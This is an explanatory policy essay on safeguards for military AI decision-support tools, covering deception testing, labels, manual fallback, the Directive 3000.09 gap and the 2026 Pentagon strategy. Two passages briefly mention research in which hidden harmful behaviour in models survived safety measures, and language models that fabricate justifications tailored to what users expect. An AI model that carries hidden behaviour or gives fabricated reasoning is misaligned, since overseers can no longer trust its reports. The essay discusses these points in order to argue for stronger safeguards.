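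A force that guards its tools poorly can also end up losing the use of them. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), writes that after a Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. Scharre considers this loss of trust even more catastrophic than the shootdowns. If Iraq had fired more missiles later, American troops might have had no Patriot defence against them because the system had lacked safeguards earlier.

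### Limits and tests

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, CSET, April 2025) recommends that commanders decide when, where and for what purpose their staff may use a tool, and withdraw it if conditions change. For example, the report would allow a language model to summarise intelligence for a trained intelligence officer, but not for a senior commander who lacks the background to notice what the summary left out. It also recommends extra scrutiny of tools that predict human behaviour, because researchers have adequately validated very few combat models that go beyond physics.

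Their precedent is the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a gun that defends ships from missiles. It can fire by itself, but crews may enable that setting only under strict conditions. This shows that armed forces can enforce such limits, though a missile heading for a ship is easier to recognise than a gradual change in the enemy's habits. The drawback of a limit is that staff may have to stop using a tool in an unfamiliar crisis, when they most want help.

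Testing can reveal where those limits should be. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and its developers quickly improved it. Testing against deception is harder because opponents keep inventing new kinds. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose simulated "military ranges" that would test tools under time pressure and in crises that could escalate. They also propose research on detecting planted weaknesses automatically. They cite research in which hidden harmful behaviour survived standard safety measures, so even thorough testing would leave some risk.

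The amount of testing needed depends on how rare a failure the force needs to rule out. A tool that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A force that wants to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is lower than that therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of one in 100 with the same confidence, it needs about 300.

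Frequent updates make this much harder. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to make new models available to users within 30 days of their public release. Completing 3,000 trials in that time would require 100 a day, and they would cover only the deceptions the testers had thought of. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends making repeated testing a permanent part of Pentagon evaluation. Repeated testing would help most if much of it were automated and a human team also tried to fool the tool.

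### Labels and second sources

A label might have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship before aircraft took off. The Pentagon already has a similar rule for software. Since September 2026, its developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, record which models and versions they used, and get human approval for changes that affect security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

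Intelligence staffs could easily adopt the same practice, but the label would have to be specific. "AI-assisted" could mean that a program corrected the spelling or that it decided what was in the cargo. If every report carried the same label, readers would soon ignore it. A label can also make people too suspicious. In Shereshevsky's study, Israeli soldiers were less willing to approve strikes based on AI intelligence. It would therefore be worth trying labels on some reports first and measuring how many errors readers catch and how many correct findings they reject.

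A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want headquarters to replace scattered spreadsheets with one shared store of data, which would prevent copying errors and confusion between versions. But they warn that officers may assume the software "already cross-checks everything" and stop checking for themselves. Scattered records are inefficient, but they occasionally let someone notice that two of them disagree. A force that merges its records should therefore deliberately keep some sources separate. Using several suppliers likewise helps only if their models have different weaknesses.

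Checking targets takes time, but it may need fewer people than expected. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to compare each of 1,000 targets with a recent image. That is about 167 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. If each check took an hour, the same shift would need 125 people. A force that had really cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 could add either number of checkers and still have far fewer staff than before.

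However, commanders may prefer to take the whole saving in staff. Probasco and colleagues warn of pressure to "do more with less", and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect leaders to underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgments still need. A rule reserving some of the saved staff for checking would help, and would be easier to enforce than a general instruction to be careful.

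### Practice without the tools

Manual fallback means keeping people able to do essential work when the software is down or they no longer trust it. If the 2003 staffing is a rough guide, 20 people working by hand could do about 1 per cent of the old cell's work. A realistic plan would therefore specify which few decisions must continue and where extra staff would come from. Keeping people trained for manual work is expensive because they would usually be slower than the software they were replacing.

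The January strategy may discourage such practice, because it orders a budget review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. If organisers started an exercise with AI and switched it off halfway through, the exercise would probably still satisfy that rule. It would also be a better test than an exercise without AI from the start, because staff would have to realise that the tool was failing, recover what information they could and decide whether to continue the operation.

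Skills may decline without practice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who handed more of their thinking to AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. These are correlations, so people who were already weaker at critical thinking may have relied more on the tools. An army could measure the effect of fallback drills by comparing units that practise them with units that do not.

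The evidence for user training is somewhat better. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did, although nobody has shown that their training was the reason. Probasco and colleagues want people who use tools for lethal decisions to pass an examination, and units to prove regularly that they can use the tools as their commander intends. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, already has a programme to train and certify users. But if the model changes every few months, users may hold certificates for a version that has since been replaced.

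Probasco and colleagues also propose that each unit appoint an officer to report AI errors to a central record, much as safety officers report accidents. This would take a modest amount of staff time and cause some embarrassment. They recommend publishing some of the reports, partly so that a rival would be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. The record would also help show how often the tools fail, if staff also counted the uses in which nothing went wrong.

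### The gap in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected these tools because a person still makes the final decision.

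The directive would cover a drone that selects a vehicle and attacks it, but not similar software that puts the same vehicle at the top of a list for an officer to approve the strike. The law of war still applies to that strike, and the Pentagon's general policies on responsible AI apply to the software, but there is no dedicated requirement to review the software before anyone relies on it to recommend targets.

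Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to cover the tools. They recommend that a named person in the chain of command be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, and that operators carefully review every such target at each stage. They also call for legal reviews of the tools and readable records of a model's reasoning. Naming an accountable person would require almost no extra resources. Carefully reviewing every target might be impossible at 1,000 targets a day unless the force hired more reviewers or chose fewer targets, and choosing fewer may be part of the recommendation's purpose.

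Records of a model's reasoning are less trustworthy, because language models can fabricate their justifications. Probasco and colleagues add that these justifications tend to match what users expect, which makes people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A log of the data the tool used and what it recommended each time would give investigators more reliable evidence.

The boundary the directive draws may also be moving. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. In a new chapter, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" replacing systems in which a person initiates them. The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.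 The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so, or whether the update covers decision support. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions and notes there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. An update that only refined that term could leave the policy gap on decision support unchanged.

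### What the January 2026 strategy changed

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Its main premise is that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the strategy as an attempt to reorganise the whole department around the idea that whoever learns and fields fastest will win.

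Several of its orders directly affect the safeguards. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law, and the "blockers" Hegseth wants to eliminate include some in testing and certification. He called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Contracts for AI services must allow any lawful use, which is the condition at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

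Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) sums up one criticism in its title. The strategy's passage on "responsible AI" covers avoiding "ideological" tuning and suppliers' restrictions on use, but not how to catch a wrong target.

The measures of success may matter more than the strategy's language. Hegseth ordered officials to track how quickly they deploy AI, how long operations take and how many people use the tools. The strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact", which could in principle include the quality of decisions. But speed and usage are far easier to measure, so programme managers have a clear reason to improve those first. The department would then be optimising a proxy in how it buys and manages tools, as well as in the tools themselves.

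Some checks remain under the strategy, because the board cannot waive laws. The defence act for 2026 provides for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing in the meantime, since the tools are already in use.

### What governments have promised

International commitments cover even less of decision support. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Their statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. A government could keep the commitment on nuclear weapons and still let software interpret warnings of an attack, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the president's options.

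The statement still has some value because it publicly rules out the most extreme form of automation, and officials can cite it if someone later proposes such a system. To cover decision support, the two governments would have to go further, for instance by promising that no nuclear warning would reach a leader without a check against a separate source. Neither could easily verify that the other was keeping this promise, but each would have its own reasons to run the checks.

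A series of international summits on responsible military AI has covered a wider range of systems. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a voluntary declaration. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. The United States and China did not endorse it, so it may shape how smaller armed forces use AI but does little to restrain the two rivals whose tools would matter most in a nuclear crisis.

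Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, offers one explanation for the weak support, which is that acting faster with AI brings a greater advantage than waiting for slow-developing international norms. If so, governments are more likely to accept safeguards that also protect their own forces, such as testing against deception, than restrictions that mainly benefit others.

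### Would more rules slow a force dangerously?

Those who oppose more rules have a point about delay, because extra review can reduce safety as well as speed. If a detector needs a year of approvals after each update, an enemy that changes its camouflage every month will always be ahead. Soldiers may then have to use an outdated tool with known faults, or turn to an unapproved chatbot because the approved one is worse.

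Analysts agree less about what causes the delays. Scharre blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change, and calls it a fallacy to blame ethics policies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that access to data was the main obstacle in the two processes they studied. Ruzic counts certification and audits among the causes, but still wants reforms to preserve democratic accountability and include ethical checks.

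Analysts can disagree even about whether a given reform will speed up or slow down military AI. In 2025, the Pentagon moved its AI office under its research and engineering branch. A former Pentagon cyber official argued in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) that this would let developers go fast without "breaking things" in current operations, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* predicted that it would create new bureaucratic barriers.

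The harm a rule does depends largely on when it takes effect. A year of approvals before anyone may use a tool is a serious disadvantage in a fast-moving war. A ten-minute check before a planned strike on a fixed building usually does very little harm, and a commander can waive it if missiles are already in the air. Annett suggests building limits such as escalation thresholds into the software and command procedures, which would be faster than sending each case to an outside reviewer. This works only if somebody sets the thresholds sensibly, which is as difficult as choosing the penalty for a wider war.

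Rules could also vary with the harm an error might do. Software that schedules ammunition trucks could go into service after brief tests, since drivers and supply officers would soon notice most of its mistakes. A tool that recommends strikes on a nuclear-armed state's radars should first be tested against deception, and its users should confirm every target with a separate source and have practised working without the tool. These stricter rules would delay only a few tools, those whose mistakes would be hardest to reverse.
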